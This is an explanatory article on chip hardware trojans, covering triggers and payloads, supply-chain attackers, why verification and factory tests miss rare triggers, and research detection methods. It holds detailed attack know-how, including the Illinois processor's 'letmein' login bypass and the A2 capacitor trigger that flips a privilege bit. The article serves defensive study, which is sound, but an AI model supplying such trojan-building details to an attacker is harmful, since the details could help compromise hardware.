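# Hardware trojans that pass functional verification and post-fabrication testing

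## What is a hardware trojan, and what checks does a chip pass before it is sold?

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip that adds, removes or weakens some of its behaviour. The name comes from software, where a trojan horse is a program disguised as another. Someone with access to the design or the factory makes the change, and the buyer receives a chip that does its advertised job and also something the buyer didn't ask for. Researchers have proposed trojans that leak secrets, give an attacker privileged access to a system, weaken a random number generator, lock up the chip's internal communication or make the circuit age early (Fern, 2016, *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*).

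Most trojans have two parts. The trigger monitors signals inside the chip and determines when the trojan acts, and the payload does the harm. Behnam (2018), in *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust*, separates combinational triggers, which respond to a particular set of values at one moment, from sequential triggers, which need a series of events. Some trojans have no trigger and act all the time. According to Yang, Hicks and colleagues in *A2*, a more complex trigger hides the trojan better while the chip runs, but it also disturbs the surrounding circuit more, which leaves more to find for anyone who measures or photographs the chip.

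Concern about hardware trojans grew out of a change in who makes chips. In the 1990s, companies that had manufactured their own chips began sending their designs to foundries, factories that make chips for many customers and spread the cost of the machinery among them. The US Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) treated this change as a matter of national security. A new leading-edge factory then cost nearly three billion dollars, and Taiwan held about two-thirds of the world's foundry capacity. The US military bought only 1 or 2% of the world's chips, down from 7% in the 1970s, so it had little influence over where new factories were built. The board's task force warned that "Trojan horses" might turn up in chips for military use, and that "electrical testing and reverse engineering cannot be relied upon" to find them.

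For that last claim, the task force cited a single briefing slide by Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, an industry research consortium. Goodall thought non-destructive verification was unlikely to work and that exhaustive signal testing was "probably" one of the hard search problems of computer science. The slide included no experiment to support his estimate. Meanwhile, the Defense Department was paying in advance for access to a foundry with security controls under its Trusted Foundry Program, which the Defense Science Board regarded as an interim measure. According to Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry*, a later task force of the same board concluded that the department could not feasibly pay for its own foundry and should stop relying on trust alone.

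### From specification to finished chip

A processor for a payment terminal starts as a written specification at a design house, the company that will sell it. The architects decide which functional blocks the chip needs and buy some of them ready-made from other firms. Engineers then describe the rest at register-transfer level (RTL), in code that states what the chip's registers and logic do in each clock cycle. A modern design can contain several hundred RTL modules. A trojan can already have entered the design by this point, and Fern names three possible sources: a specification that someone has steered towards a weak algorithm, a rogue engineer, and a bought block with functions its seller hasn't disclosed.

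Next, a synthesis program converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The program builds it from standard cells, which are ready-made gates and storage elements in a library. Another program places the cells in rows and routes the wires to produce the layout, a drawing of every shape on the chip. The layout goes to the foundry as a GDSII file. The design house does this back-end work itself or hires a specialist firm.

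All of these steps run on software that the design house did not write. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, argue that an attacker outside the company could therefore reach the design by compromising a tool or a code library that a tool depends on. They count 717 such possible attacks and rate 60 as highly feasible. The counts come from combining entry points, mechanisms and design stages in a taxonomy, so they show how much there is to defend but are little guide to how often an attack would succeed. The team implemented three of the attacks on an open-source design flow.

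The foundry turns the layout into masks, prints the circuit onto wafers and cuts the wafers into chips. The foundry or its contractors package and test the chips. Someone then loads keys and other data onto them, and they go on sale.

In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) say that a trojan can enter a chip only during design, the integration of bought blocks, or manufacture, all of which happen before packaging. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of attacks on sensors, adds the companies that assemble and maintain the device as possible sources, since they can swap components or alter the circuit board's wiring. The two accounts are compatible because an attacker has little chance of changing the silicon after packaging but can still change the hardware around it.

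### Checking the design

Functional verification checks, before manufacture, that a chip's design behaves as specified. Fern puts its share at over 70% of development resources, and Behnam at about 60% of design effort.

Most functional verification is simulation. A program executes the RTL on chosen inputs, and engineers compare the outputs with the expected ones. They cannot try every input, so they judge when they have tested enough by measuring coverage, which includes the share of code lines that ran, the branches the simulation took, and how many situations on a checklist came up. Coverage shows that the tests exercised a piece of code, but not that they used the values that matter. For example, a line of RTL can compare an input with a secret number and choose its result based on the comparison. That line runs in every cycle and counts as covered, even if the comparison never succeeds.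 Behnam warns that a trojan may remain in a design with 100% code coverage.

Formal methods prove properties of a design instead of testing a sample of inputs. In property checking, an engineer writes a rule, for example that the processor enters its privileged mode only through a reset or an exception. A solver then either proves that the rule holds in every reachable state or produces a sequence of inputs that breaks it. The proof covers all inputs, but only for the rules the engineer wrote, and the solver may fail to reach a result on large designs.

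Equivalence checking compares two versions of a design. The tool feeds both versions the same input *x* and combines each pair of corresponding outputs in an exclusive-or (XOR) gate, which gives 1 exactly when the two differ. It then joins all those results in one OR gate. If the versions compute outputs *f*₁, *f*₂, … and *g*₁, *g*₂, …, a solver searches for an *x* that satisfies

(*f*₁(*x*) ⊕ *g*₁(*x*)) ∨ (*f*₂(*x*) ⊕ *g*₂(*x*)) ∨ … = 1.

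If no input makes two versions of a design produce different outputs, the versions are equivalent. Design houses use this comparison to confirm that the netlist produced by synthesis matches the RTL. Further checks confirm that the layout matches the netlist, follows the foundry's design rules and meets the chip's timing requirements.

Each comparison needs a reference, and engineers call a design or chip that they trust to be free of trojans a golden reference. In ordinary practice, the RTL becomes golden once verification is over. Fern points out how much then depends on the RTL. The tools that translate it into a layout are good at preserving what it contains, including any trojan. Checking the RTL against the specification cannot rule out a trojan either, because nobody can specify what billions of transistors should do in every cycle, and verification does not check unspecified behavior.

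### Testing the chip

Post-fabrication tests instead check each chip for manufacturing flaws. A speck of dust can break a wire or join two, and the manufacturer needs to find the faulty chips quickly and cheaply.

Trying all inputs is out of the question here too. A block with 64 inputs has 2⁶⁴ input patterns, about 18 billion billion. Test engineers therefore work from a fault model, a list of the ways in which a circuit might break. The standard one is the stuck-at model, which supposes that a single wire is stuck permanently at 0 or at 1. If the block has 10,000 wires, the list has 20,000 entries, and one input pattern usually exposes many of them. (Delay tests apply similar reasoning to signals that arrive late.)

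A single AND gate shows what stuck-at testing can catch and what it can miss. The gate should output 1 only when both inputs are 1. Three patterns, 11, 01 and 10, expose every possible stuck-at fault on its inputs and output, so the test doesn't need to include 00. Suppose someone has replaced the gate with an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 whenever its inputs are equal. The XNOR gate gives the correct output for all three patterns and the wrong one for 00, so it passes a test that fully covers the fault model. In a real chip, patterns meant for neighbouring gates would probably apply 00 by accident, but the stuck-at model doesn't require it.

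Automatic test pattern generation programs take the netlist and compute, for each fault on the fault list, an input that makes the healthy and faulty circuits give visibly different outputs. A chip's response also depends on the state of its flip-flops, which each store one bit, and setting that state from the outside could take millions of cycles. Designers solve this with scan chains, which link the flip-flops into one long line in test mode. The tester can then shift in any state, run the chip for one cycle and shift the result out.

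An attacker at the foundry who adds flip-flops has good reason to keep them off the scan chain. Jain, Zhou and Guin explain in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* that extra elements in the chain would make the chip fail its test. The tester therefore can't set or read the trojan's memory.

Many chips also have built-in self-test circuitry, which feeds the chip fixed inputs, compresses the outputs into a short checksum and compares the checksum with a stored value. The self-test can run again after the chip leaves the factory, when external test equipment is harder to use.

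All these techniques look for accidental defects in the intended circuit. The pattern generator draws its list of faults from the design house's netlist, so the list doesn't include a gate that the foundry has added. Unlike random defects, a trojan is placed by an attacker who chooses the location and may know the test patterns. Yang and colleagues assume that a trusted party tests the chips and that the attacker doesn't know the test cases, but Jain and colleagues write that production tests take place at the foundry, which can therefore see the patterns and build a trojan that stays inactive under them. The second assumption is safer, and the Defense Science Board found as early as 2005 that most chip testing happened outside the United States. Although no trojan can be inserted during testing, Rekhi and colleagues class it as a security-critical stage because a compromised tester can let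 anything through.

### Bugs, defects and debug ports

A hardware trojan is both deliberate and hidden, which distinguishes it from design bugs, manufacturing defects and documented debug features. A design bug is an error present in every copy of the chip, while a manufacturing defect is a physical flaw in some copies. A documented debug feature is deliberate and often very powerful. The standard JTAG port, for instance, can give an engineer access to the chip's internal state, but the manual describes it, so the buyer can plan for it.

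The circuit alone therefore does not always show whether it is a trojan. Hashmat and colleagues mention that a tampered design tool could introduce a hidden JTAG port. The same port might exist because an engineer needed it in the laboratory and the company left it out of the manual. That port is deliberate, unknown to the buyer, and usable by anyone who finds it. Fern, like most researchers, reserves the word trojan for malicious functionality, so the port would count as a trojan only if someone had added it with malicious intent. Inspecting the silicon cannot reveal that intent, which is one reason why reports of trojans in real products are so hard to judge.

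### Two attackers

Research on trojans mostly assumes one of two attackers, and they leave the defender with very different things to trust.

In the malicious-designer model, the attacker is an engineer at the design house or the supplier of a bought block, and the trojan is in the RTL from the start. The defender still has the written specification, along with any tests and models that someone else derived from it independently. Everything further down is suspect. An equivalence check will pass, because the RTL and the netlist both contain the trojan, and a photograph of the finished chip will match the layout perfectly. (If the attacker tampers later, say during synthesis, the RTL is still a valid reference and an equivalence check has a real chance.)

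In the malicious-foundry model, the design is clean but the manufactured chip contains a trojan. Yang and colleagues, whose A2 trojan needs as little as one added gate, assume that the GDSII layout file perfectly implements the specification at the digital level. Their attacker cannot enlarge the chip or move existing components, and so can only alter existing circuits or fill empty space, after some reverse engineering to find a worthwhile target. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) assumes a more limited attacker, who only replaces one standard cell with another from the same library. A single foundry employee with access to the files could do this, as could an outsider who intercepted the layout on its way to the foundry.

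If the foundry is the attacker, the defender still has the RTL, the netlist and the layout, and can grind a chip open, photograph it with a scanning electron microscope (SEM) and compare the images with the layout. A golden chip, meaning one known to be free of trojans, is harder to get because chips made from the same masks may all carry the same trojan. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) addresses this shortage by proposing to test chips by their electromagnetic emissions without any reference.

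Rekhi and colleagues consider the designer more dangerous than the manufacturer. On their scale, a conspiracy of designer, integrator and manufacturer scores 10. Without the manufacturer it scores 8, and without the designer it scores 6. These scores are rankings, not measurements. One reason for the ranking is sound: a designer knows the chip's internals and can pick a trigger condition that almost never occurs. The other reason is that a manufacturer has to add hardware, which makes the trojan easier to detect. This looks weaker now that Dorschel and colleagues have built a trojan by exchanging cells alone. A better argument for the same ranking is that the defender can check the manufacturer's work against a complete layout, but can check the designer's work only against a written specification. Yang and colleagues point out one advantage for the manufacturer, which receives the layout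 after most of the verification is over.

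## Why do ordinary tests miss a rarely triggered circuit?

A malicious designer or foundry needs the trojan to stay inactive until the chip has passed its tests. According to *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026), most stealthy trojans therefore activate only in response to a rare internal value, a rare input pattern or a long series of events. The attacker needs a condition that almost never occurs by chance but that they can cause deliberately.

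Suppose a trigger compares *k* signals with a secret value, and each test puts a fresh random value on those signals. A single test fires the trigger with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the probability that at least one of *N* tests fires it is

*P* = 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᴺ.

When *N* is much smaller than 2ᵏ, the chance that *N* random tests fire the trigger is close to *N*/2ᵏ. Doubling the number of tests doubles the chance, and adding one bit to the trigger halves it. Even 2ᵏ random tests fire the trigger only about 63% of the time, because they repeat some values and skip others. The table assumes a billion tests a second.

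| Bits compared | Time to try every value once | Chance of firing in an hour of random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 seconds | practically certain |
| 40 | 18 minutes | 96% |
| 48 | 3.3 days | 1.3% |
| 56 | 2.3 years | 1 in 20,000 |
| 64 | 585 years | 1 in 5 million |

A billion tests a second is optimistic, since it requires a new test in every cycle of a 1 GHz chip. If the tester has to load each test through a scan chain of 1,000 flip-flops, every duration in the table becomes about a thousand times longer.

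The number of gates an attacker needs grows far more slowly than the number of values a tester must try. Fern added trojans to a circuit for AES, the standard encryption algorithm. A trojan with an 8-bit trigger took the equivalent of 32 simple gates, and one with a 64-bit trigger took 125, about half a percent of the circuit's area. The longer trigger needed roughly four times as many gates but multiplied the number of values to try by 2⁵⁶, or about 72 million billion.

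### Sequences and clocks

The triggers above are combinational. How hard a sequential trigger is to hit by accident depends on what it does with a wrong input.

Take a trigger that needs four particular 16-bit values in order. If they must arrive in four consecutive tests, the trigger is as hard to hit as a single 64-bit value. For *m* values of *k* bits each, Fern gives the probability of activation during *t* random tests as

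1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏᵐ)ᵗ⁻ᵐ⁺¹.

If the trigger instead keeps its progress when other inputs come in between, each value takes 65,536 random tests on average to appear, and all four take about 262,000, or a quarter of a millisecond at the table's rate. Most of the trigger's protection against random testing therefore comes from starting again after a wrong input.

Many sequential triggers use a counter. Jain and colleagues distinguish counters that advance each time a condition occurs from counters that start when the condition occurs and then advance on every clock cycle. Counting occurrences hides a trojan from random tests less well than matching many input bits at once. A trigger that waits for 8,192 occurrences of one 8-bit value needs about 2 million random tests on average. In Fern's AES circuit, that trojan took 295 gates, while one that compared all 128 input bits took 232, and no feasible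 amount of random testing would trigger it. Counting works better against a factory test of a few thousand patterns, which ends long before the counter is full.

A pure time bomb counts clock cycles from the moment the chip powers up and needs no input at all. The table's middle column also applies to such counters on a 1 GHz chip: a 32-bit counter runs out in about four seconds, and a 56-bit counter after more than two years. The attacker gives up control over the moment of attack, and an ordinary counter loses its count when the power goes off, so regular power resets can keep it from ever finishing. (Some analog triggers do their counting with the charge on a capacitor.)

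### What full fault coverage leaves out

A factory test can reach 100% stuck-at coverage even if the foundry has added any of these triggers to the chip, because the fault list covers only the intended netlist.

Test patterns might fire the trigger by luck, but they are chosen to reveal faults, which makes this less likely. Dupuis, Flottes and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Protection against Hardware Trojans with Logic Testing*, in which two trees of OR gates feed one AND gate. To detect a fault in one tree, the tester must hold the other tree's output at 1, because a 0 there would make the AND gate output 0 with or without the fault. Testing for faults in the trees or the AND gate never requires both trees to output 0 together. An attacker can therefore add a gate that responds only to that combination, and fire it later by setting every input to 0.

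A stuck-at test has to control one suspect signal at a time, but a trojan test has to set several at once, and the tester doesn't know which ones. Dupuis and colleagues calculate that there are more than 4 million ways to choose two to four signals from a set of 100.

A test can fire the trigger and still miss the trojan. According to *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), detection depends on both the rarity of the trigger and whether the payload reaches an observable output. If a payload flips one input of an AND gate while the other input is 0, the output stays 0 and the tester sees nothing. A payload that leaks a key through the chip's power consumption may never produce a wrong output, and a trojan that stays within unspecified behaviour violates no rule the tester could check.

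Other payloads are obvious as soon as they act. In *TroPUF*, Marcarelli and Rezaei (2026) simulated trojans inside physical unclonable functions, circuits that turn tiny manufacturing differences into a fingerprint for each chip. One trigger fires only after three specific 64-bit inputs arrive in order, and a wrong input resets the sequence. While the trojans were dormant, the standard quality measures barely differed from those of the clean design. After activation, the randomness of the outputs fell from above 99% to below 3%. The dormant result was nearly inevitable, because the simulation left out physical delays and an inactive payload does not change the logic. It still illustrates how little a quality test can reveal about a trojan it has not triggered.

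### The Illinois malicious processor

The attacks described so far corrupt or leak particular signals. In 2008, King, Tucek and colleagues at the University of Illinois showed that a small trigger could also give an attacker control of a whole computer. For *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, they changed the RTL of Leon3, an open-source processor, in two ways and ran Linux on the modified versions, using a reprogrammable chip. The unmodified processor had 1,787,958 gates.

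One version adds 68 lines of code and 959 gates, increasing the gate count by about 0.05%. A small state machine monitors the data bus for a particular sequence of bytes. After the sequence appears, the processor stops checking whether a program is allowed to access protected memory. The team wrote an ordinary program that puts the sequence on the bus, finds the operating system's record of its own process, and gives itself administrator rights.

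The other version adds 1,341 gates and gives a remote attacker access. The attacker sends the computer an unsolicited network packet. The operating system has to read the packet and compute a checksum to decide whether to discard it, and this brings the trigger bytes into the processor. The processor then loads hidden instructions from the packet into a reserved part of its cache. When somebody logs in with the password "letmein", these instructions make the password check succeed for any account, including the administrator's, and then remove themselves.

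King and colleagues found that this login attack slowed other programs on the machine by an average of 1.34%, compared with 1.32% when an intruder used the real administrator password on an unmodified processor and stole the same file. They also used the second design to steal users' passwords, but evaluated that attack only in a simulator.

The trigger sequence can be as long as the attacker likes, and eight bytes are enough for the last row of the table above. Trying all the processor's internal states is even less promising. In King and colleagues' example, a modest processor with sixteen 32-bit registers and 80 kilobytes of cache holds 655,872 bits, which allow 2⁶⁵⁵⁸⁷² states. They conclude that a circuit that waits for a specific input "will almost certainly pass testing". They did not put their processor through a commercial verification campaign or a factory test, so this is an inference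 from the number of possibilities. It seems right for tests that only apply inputs and watch outputs. An engineer who read the code would have a better chance of finding the circuit, since those 68 lines would need an explanation.

### Tests aimed at rare signals

Testers who can't test everything can guess which triggers an attacker would choose. In *MERO* (2009), Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues assumed that an attacker would combine a few internal signals that each rarely take a certain value. Their program simulates the clean netlist on random inputs and lists every signal that takes one of its two values at most 20% of the time. It then changes random test patterns one bit at a time and keeps the changes that bring more of the listed signals to their rare values. The goal is to bring each listed signal to its rare value at least 1,000 times, which makes it more likely that several signals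 will take their rare values at once.

How often they coincide depends on the number of signals in the trigger. If *q* independent signals take their rare values with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_q, and the tests bring each to its rare value at least *N* times, Chakraborty and colleagues expect the full combination to occur

*S* = *c* · *N* · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · … · *p*_q

times, where *c* is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. With *N* = 1,000, *c* = 1 and every probability at 0.2, a four-signal trigger should fire about eight times. An eight-signal trigger should fire 0.013 times, which in practice means never.

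The method was tried in simulation on eight small benchmark circuits, with up to 100,000 randomly chosen trojans in each. The table gives the average percentage of trojans that the tests triggered, and the percentage whose effect also reached a point where a tester could see it.

| Test patterns | Two-signal triggers: triggered | Two-signal triggers: detected | Four-signal triggers: triggered | Four-signal triggers: detected |
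|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck-at patterns | 74.6 | 58.1 | 19.7 | 13.4 |
| 100,000 random patterns | 98.8 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 72.3 |
| MERO | 99.4 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 82.8 |

The stuck-at patterns missed most of the four-signal trojans, which is good evidence that ordinary factory tests are poor at finding even small triggers. MERO's advantage over random patterns is mainly that it needs fewer of them. For two-signal triggers, it needed about 14,500 patterns on average, 85% fewer than random testing. In tests on 32-state counters that advance on a two-signal condition, MERO triggered 92.6% of them and random patterns triggered 82.3%.

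Random patterns did so well because many of these trojans weren't very rare. Four independent signals at the 20% limit coincide once in 625 tests on average. A real attacker would look for the rarest combination they could still produce on demand, rather than draw a trigger at random from the list. The percentages therefore probably overstate how well all three kinds of test would detect a real attacker's trojan.

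A later method added a genetic algorithm and a logic solver to find patterns for the hardest triggers. *AdaTest* (2022) credits it with better trigger coverage than MERO, but notes that it generates tests slowly and uses a lot of memory. Both methods still assume that a rare trigger is made of rare signals. Dupuis and colleagues tested that assumption on three benchmark circuits by pairing signals that are each easy to set to 0 or 1. About 2.5% of the resulting triggers never fired during a million random patterns, although some input could activate them. A tester would have to find every such combination, because an attacker needs only one.

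### Every value on every small group of inputs

Searching for rare signals doesn't help a tester locate a trojan's trigger in an encryption circuit. AES, for example, begins by mixing the input text with a secret key. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't reliably control any signal after that step, so a usable trigger has to read the 128 input bits directly, which are all equally easy to set. One known payload causes encryption faults that let an attacker recover the whole key from as few as two faulty outputs.

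Fern assumes that the trigger reads at most *k* of the *n* input bits, and applies every possible value to every group of *k* bits. This takes far fewer tests than it seems to, because each pattern covers many groups at once. For example, the five patterns 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 apply all four possible values to every pair of bits in a four-bit input.

For groups of eight among 128 bits, the construction relies on a simple fact: any 8-bit value contains either at most four ones or at most three zeros. The test set therefore consists of every 128-bit pattern with exactly four ones and every pattern with exactly three zeros, about 11 million in all. In general the smallest set has

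C(*n*, ⌊*k*/2⌋) + C(*n*, *k* − ⌊*k*/2⌋ − 1)

patterns, where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n* and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At a billion tests a second, the set for eight bits takes a hundredth of a second and the set for 16 bits less than half an hour. The set for 32 bits has about 2⁶⁷ patterns and would take thousands of years.

The method guarantees activation within its limits, which MERO cannot do, but just outside them it can do worse than random patterns. Suppose the tester plans for an eight-bit trigger and the actual trigger reads 16 bits. A 16-bit value with eight ones and eight zeros fits neither kind of pattern, so the test set never produces it. Fern calculates that the set has only a 4.9% chance of firing a 16-bit trigger, while the same number of random patterns would almost certainly fire it. Fern also considers a mixed set of about 33,000 patterns,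 half of them random. This set is guaranteed to fire any trigger of up to five bits and has a 21% chance of firing a 16-bit one, compared with 39% for the same number of random patterns.

Triggers that require a sequence of values are even harder to activate. If the trigger requires the same value *m* times in a row, the tester can repeat each pattern *m* times. If it requires *m* different values in a row, the number of tests needed is the size of the original test set raised to the power *m*. A sequence of four 8-bit values requires more than 2⁹² tests.

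The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the tester's estimate of *k*. Fern argues that a foundry has little room for a wide trigger, and cites an experiment in which a layout tool could not fit even 16 extra AND gates into a chip that was 99% full. The argument is reasonable if the chip is crowded and the attacker leaves the existing layout alone. It does not apply to the supplier of a bought block, who, as Fern acknowledges, has practically no limit on size.

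### Processors without a netlist

MERO also needs the clean netlist, which a company that buys a finished processor doesn't have. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) try to get around this by using an open-source processor with the same instruction set. Such processors have many internal events in common, such as a cache refill or a misaligned memory access, so an event that is rare in the open-source processor is probably rare in the closed one too.

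The team ran benchmark programs on an open-source processor called Cappuccino and recorded how often each signal changed or took its less common value. They then had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, describe the rare signals as events and write test programs to produce them. When a program failed to compile, ran too long or missed its event, the system sent the model the error or some successful examples and had it try again.

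Hasan and colleagues then ran the programs on two other open processors that stood in for closed ones. On Marocchino, which shares Cappuccino's instruction set, the programs triggered 253 of 304 rare events, or 83%. They triggered just under 80% in the parts that fetch instructions and access memory, and 100% in the part that decodes instructions. On PicoRV32, which has a different instruction set, they triggered 86 of 101 rare events. For triggers that combine several events, coverage on Marocchino ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%, depending on the part of the processor.

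Hasan and colleagues describe these as the rarest 5% of events, but the 5% is a limit on how often a signal is active, and 39% of all the events they considered on Marocchino fall under it. They also left out signals that never changed while the benchmarks ran on Cappuccino, though an attacker might like those best. They acknowledge that coverage may drop when the target has features that the borrowed design lacks, such as error correction or memory protection.

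A bigger limitation is that a test can trigger an event without revealing the trojan. COVERT counts an event as triggered when a simulation trace shows more activity on the event's signal than an empty program causes. The buyer of a closed chip has no such trace and would have to notice the payload's effect from outside the chip. The experiments did not include payloads, so they do not measure how often a buyer would notice one.

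The Illinois trigger would escape all three methods if its byte sequence were long enough. Most bits on a busy data bus change all the time, so MERO and COVERT are unlikely to target them, and Fern's test sets become impossibly large for a long run of different bytes. Dupuis and colleagues point out that an attacker can also check a trojan beforehand by running the published test methods on it and changing the trigger until none of them sets it off.

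## How does an analog trojan hide below the digital design?

A digital trigger that counts events stores the count in flip-flops with gates around them, and even a modest counter takes dozens of cells. In 2016, Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan replaced the counter with a capacitor, which stores electric charge. In their trojan, A2, the capacitor's voltage rises a little each time a chosen wire switches. Once the voltage is high enough, the trojan gives a program with ordinary rights full control of the processor. An attacker at the foundry adds the circuit to an empty spot in a finished layout.

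A2 is an analog circuit because it works with voltages between logic 0 and logic 1, which digital design tools ignore.

### Counting with charge

The trigger contains a small capacitor and a larger main one. While the chosen wire is at 0, the small capacitor charges up to the supply voltage, *V*_DD. When the wire goes to 1, transistors disconnect the small capacitor from the supply and connect it to the main one. Charge then flows between the two until their voltages are equal. If the main capacitor was at voltage *V*₀ beforehand, it rises by

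Δ*V* = *C*_unit (*V*_DD − *V*₀) / (*C*_unit + *C*_main),

where *C*_unit and *C*_main are the capacitances of the small and the main capacitor. Each time the wire goes down to 0 and back up to 1, which counts here as one toggle, the main capacitor gains another step.

If the small capacitor has one ninth the capacitance of the main one, the fraction in the formula is one tenth. Each toggle then raises the main capacitor's voltage by a tenth of the remaining difference from the supply voltage, so after *n* toggles the voltage is *V*_DD(1 − 0.9ⁿ). It reaches 46.9% of the supply voltage after six toggles and 52.2% after seven, so a trigger with its threshold at half the supply voltage fires on the seventh toggle.

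Real transistors leak even when they are switched off, and a capacitor this small soon loses its charge. If leakage removes 2% of the supply voltage between toggles, the trigger still fires, but on the ninth toggle. If the wire toggles at a quarter of that speed, the capacitor leaks for four times as long and loses 8% between toggles. Its voltage then levels off at 28%, and the trigger never fires.

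| Toggles | No leakage | 2% lost between toggles | 8% lost between toggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% | 13% |
| 5 | 41% | 35% | 16% |
| 7 | 52% | 44% | 18% |
| 9 | 61% | 51% | 20% |
| Limit | 100% | 82% | 28% |

Guo, Zhu and colleagues, in *When Capacitors Attack*, derive the slowest toggling rate that can fire a trigger of this kind. With a leakage current *I*_leak and a threshold voltage *V*_th, the rate *f* has to satisfy

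*f* > *I*_leak / (*C*_unit (*V*_DD − *V*_th)).

The fraction's denominator is the charge that one more toggle can add when the main capacitor's voltage is at the threshold. If more charge than that leaks away between toggles, the voltage can't rise past the threshold.

A2's capacitor leaks its charge within microseconds, so only a fast burst of toggles fires the trojan, and it resets itself without extra circuitry. This gives A2 an advantage over a digital counter, which could add up events hours apart and reach its limit after weeks of normal use.

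When the voltage crosses the threshold, a detector circuit changes its output and activates the payload, a single ordinary gate on the line that sets or resets a particular flip-flop. Chips use such lines at power-up to put flip-flops into a known state. The lines work independently of the clock, so an extra gate on one of them causes no timing problem. A2 targets the flip-flop that holds the processor's privilege bit, which is 0 for ordinary programs and 1 for the operating system, and forces it to 1.

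The attacker needs a wire that rarely switches in normal use but that a program can easily toggle on purpose. Yang and colleagues simulated the processor running a benchmark program and found that about 3% of its wires hardly ever switched. They picked the wire that signals a division by zero. Normal software has little reason to divide by zero repeatedly, but an attacker's program can do it in a tight loop without special privileges. On this processor, a division by zero only sets a flag, so the loop doesn't alert the operating system.

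### Triggers with several stages

A badly written program might still divide by zero a dozen times in quick succession and set off the trojan by accident. To make this less likely, Yang and colleagues combine several capacitor triggers with ordinary logic gates. Each trigger outputs 0 when it has fired. An OR gate outputs 0 only if all its inputs are 0, so a trojan that joins two triggers with an OR gate activates only when both have fired. With an AND gate, either trigger is enough, which gives the attacker more ways to write the attack program. Larger combinations are possible, such as a trojan that needs trigger C and either A or B.

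When both triggers have to fire, the attacker can switch back and forth between the two wires, but each wire then toggles only half as fast and must still stay above its minimum rate. Alternatively, the attacker can fire one trigger completely, then fire the other before the charge in the first leaks away. The team's two-stage version uses wires that indicate whether a division is signed or unsigned, and its attack program alternates between the two. Yang and colleagues expected that ordinary compilers would not produce code that alternates between them quickly.

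### Why simulation misses the trigger

A defender can simulate the trojan only with a circuit description that includes it. That description could come from a dishonest back-end firm or from a buyer who has reconstructed the circuit from a finished chip.

Even then, a digital simulator would not help. It assigns each wire a 0, a 1 or "unknown" and updates the value when an upstream signal changes. It cannot represent a wire at 47% of the supply voltage, or one whose voltage drops 2% between events, and these levels and losses determine when A2 fires.

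Circuit simulators such as SPICE do calculate voltages, by solving the equations for current and voltage throughout the circuit at very short time steps. This is practical for a trigger of about ten transistors but not for a whole processor running thousands of clock cycles, so Yang and colleagues had to manufacture a chip to find out whether the complete attack worked.

Some tools simulate most of a chip digitally and only selected cells as analog circuits. Hou, He and colleagues (2018) used one to simulate an A2-style trojan they had put into their own processor, in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*. The simulation reproduced the attack, but the engineer has to tell the tool which cells are analog, so a defender would need to have already found the trojan.

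### Ten chips from Michigan

Yang and colleagues built a 2.1 mm² chip containing the open-source OR1200 processor, using a 65 nm manufacturing process. Each chip had a one-stage trojan targeting the privilege bit, a two-stage trojan targeting a bit the system didn't otherwise use, and separate copies of the triggers for direct measurement. The team tested ten chips at six temperatures from −25 to 100°C, and both trojans changed their target bits in every test.

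The one-stage trojan uses the chip's standard transistors. The two-stage trojan has a capacitor with thicker insulation, of the kind normally found near a chip's input and output pins, so it leaks much less. The next table shows the average number of toggles each kind of trigger needed at 25°C and the normal supply voltage of 1 volt.

| Trigger | Toggling rate (MHz) | Toggles needed, measured | Toggles needed, simulated |
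|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transistors | 120 | 7.4 | 7 |
| Standard transistors | 34.3 | 8.4 | 8 |
| Standard transistors | 10.9 | 11.6 | 10 |
| Thick insulation | 120 | 12.6 | 14 |
| Thick insulation | 9.2 | 11.6 | 13 |
| Thick insulation | 1.9 | 13.5 | 12 |

These results follow the theory closely. With the leaky standard transistors, slower toggling takes more toggles to fire the trigger, and at 10.9 MHz two of the ten chips could not be triggered. Simulating the trigger alone predicted the toggle counts well, which matters to an attacker who can't afford a trial run at a factory. The simulation was less accurate for retention time, which is how long the trigger stays fired after the wire stops toggling. The standard version stayed fired for about 1 microsecond, close to the prediction, but the version with thick insulation stayed fired for about 5 microseconds instead of the predicted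 25. Even 5 microseconds is ample for a two-stage attack, since a stage fires in about a tenth of a microsecond at 120 MHz.

Leakage increases steeply with temperature, so hot chips generally needed more toggles, at a faster rate, to trigger the trojan. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this to make temperature part of the trigger. A trojan that fires only in the cold would stay inactive during any test in a warm room.

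Neither trojan fired accidentally when the team ran five programs from MiBench, a set of benchmarks for small embedded processors, at the same six temperatures.

The trigger measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about 0.0006% of the chip. The paper's text gives a looser bound of "less than 0.08%". Yang and colleagues also built a digital counter that does the same job, using 91 cells and 382 square micrometres, about 30 times the trigger's area. They describe A2 as a single gate by counting the whole custom trigger as one gate and leaving out the ordinary gate that delivers the payload.

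The trojan's power consumption was too small for the researchers' equipment to measure directly. In simulation, with the attack program toggling the wire as fast as it could, the standard version used 0.5 microwatts and the other used 5.3 nanowatts. The processor used between 16.6 and 23.7 milliwatts depending on the benchmark, a difference about 14,000 times the power of the standard version. Hou and colleagues later measured 123.1 milliwatts on their own chip both with the trojan active and with it disabled.

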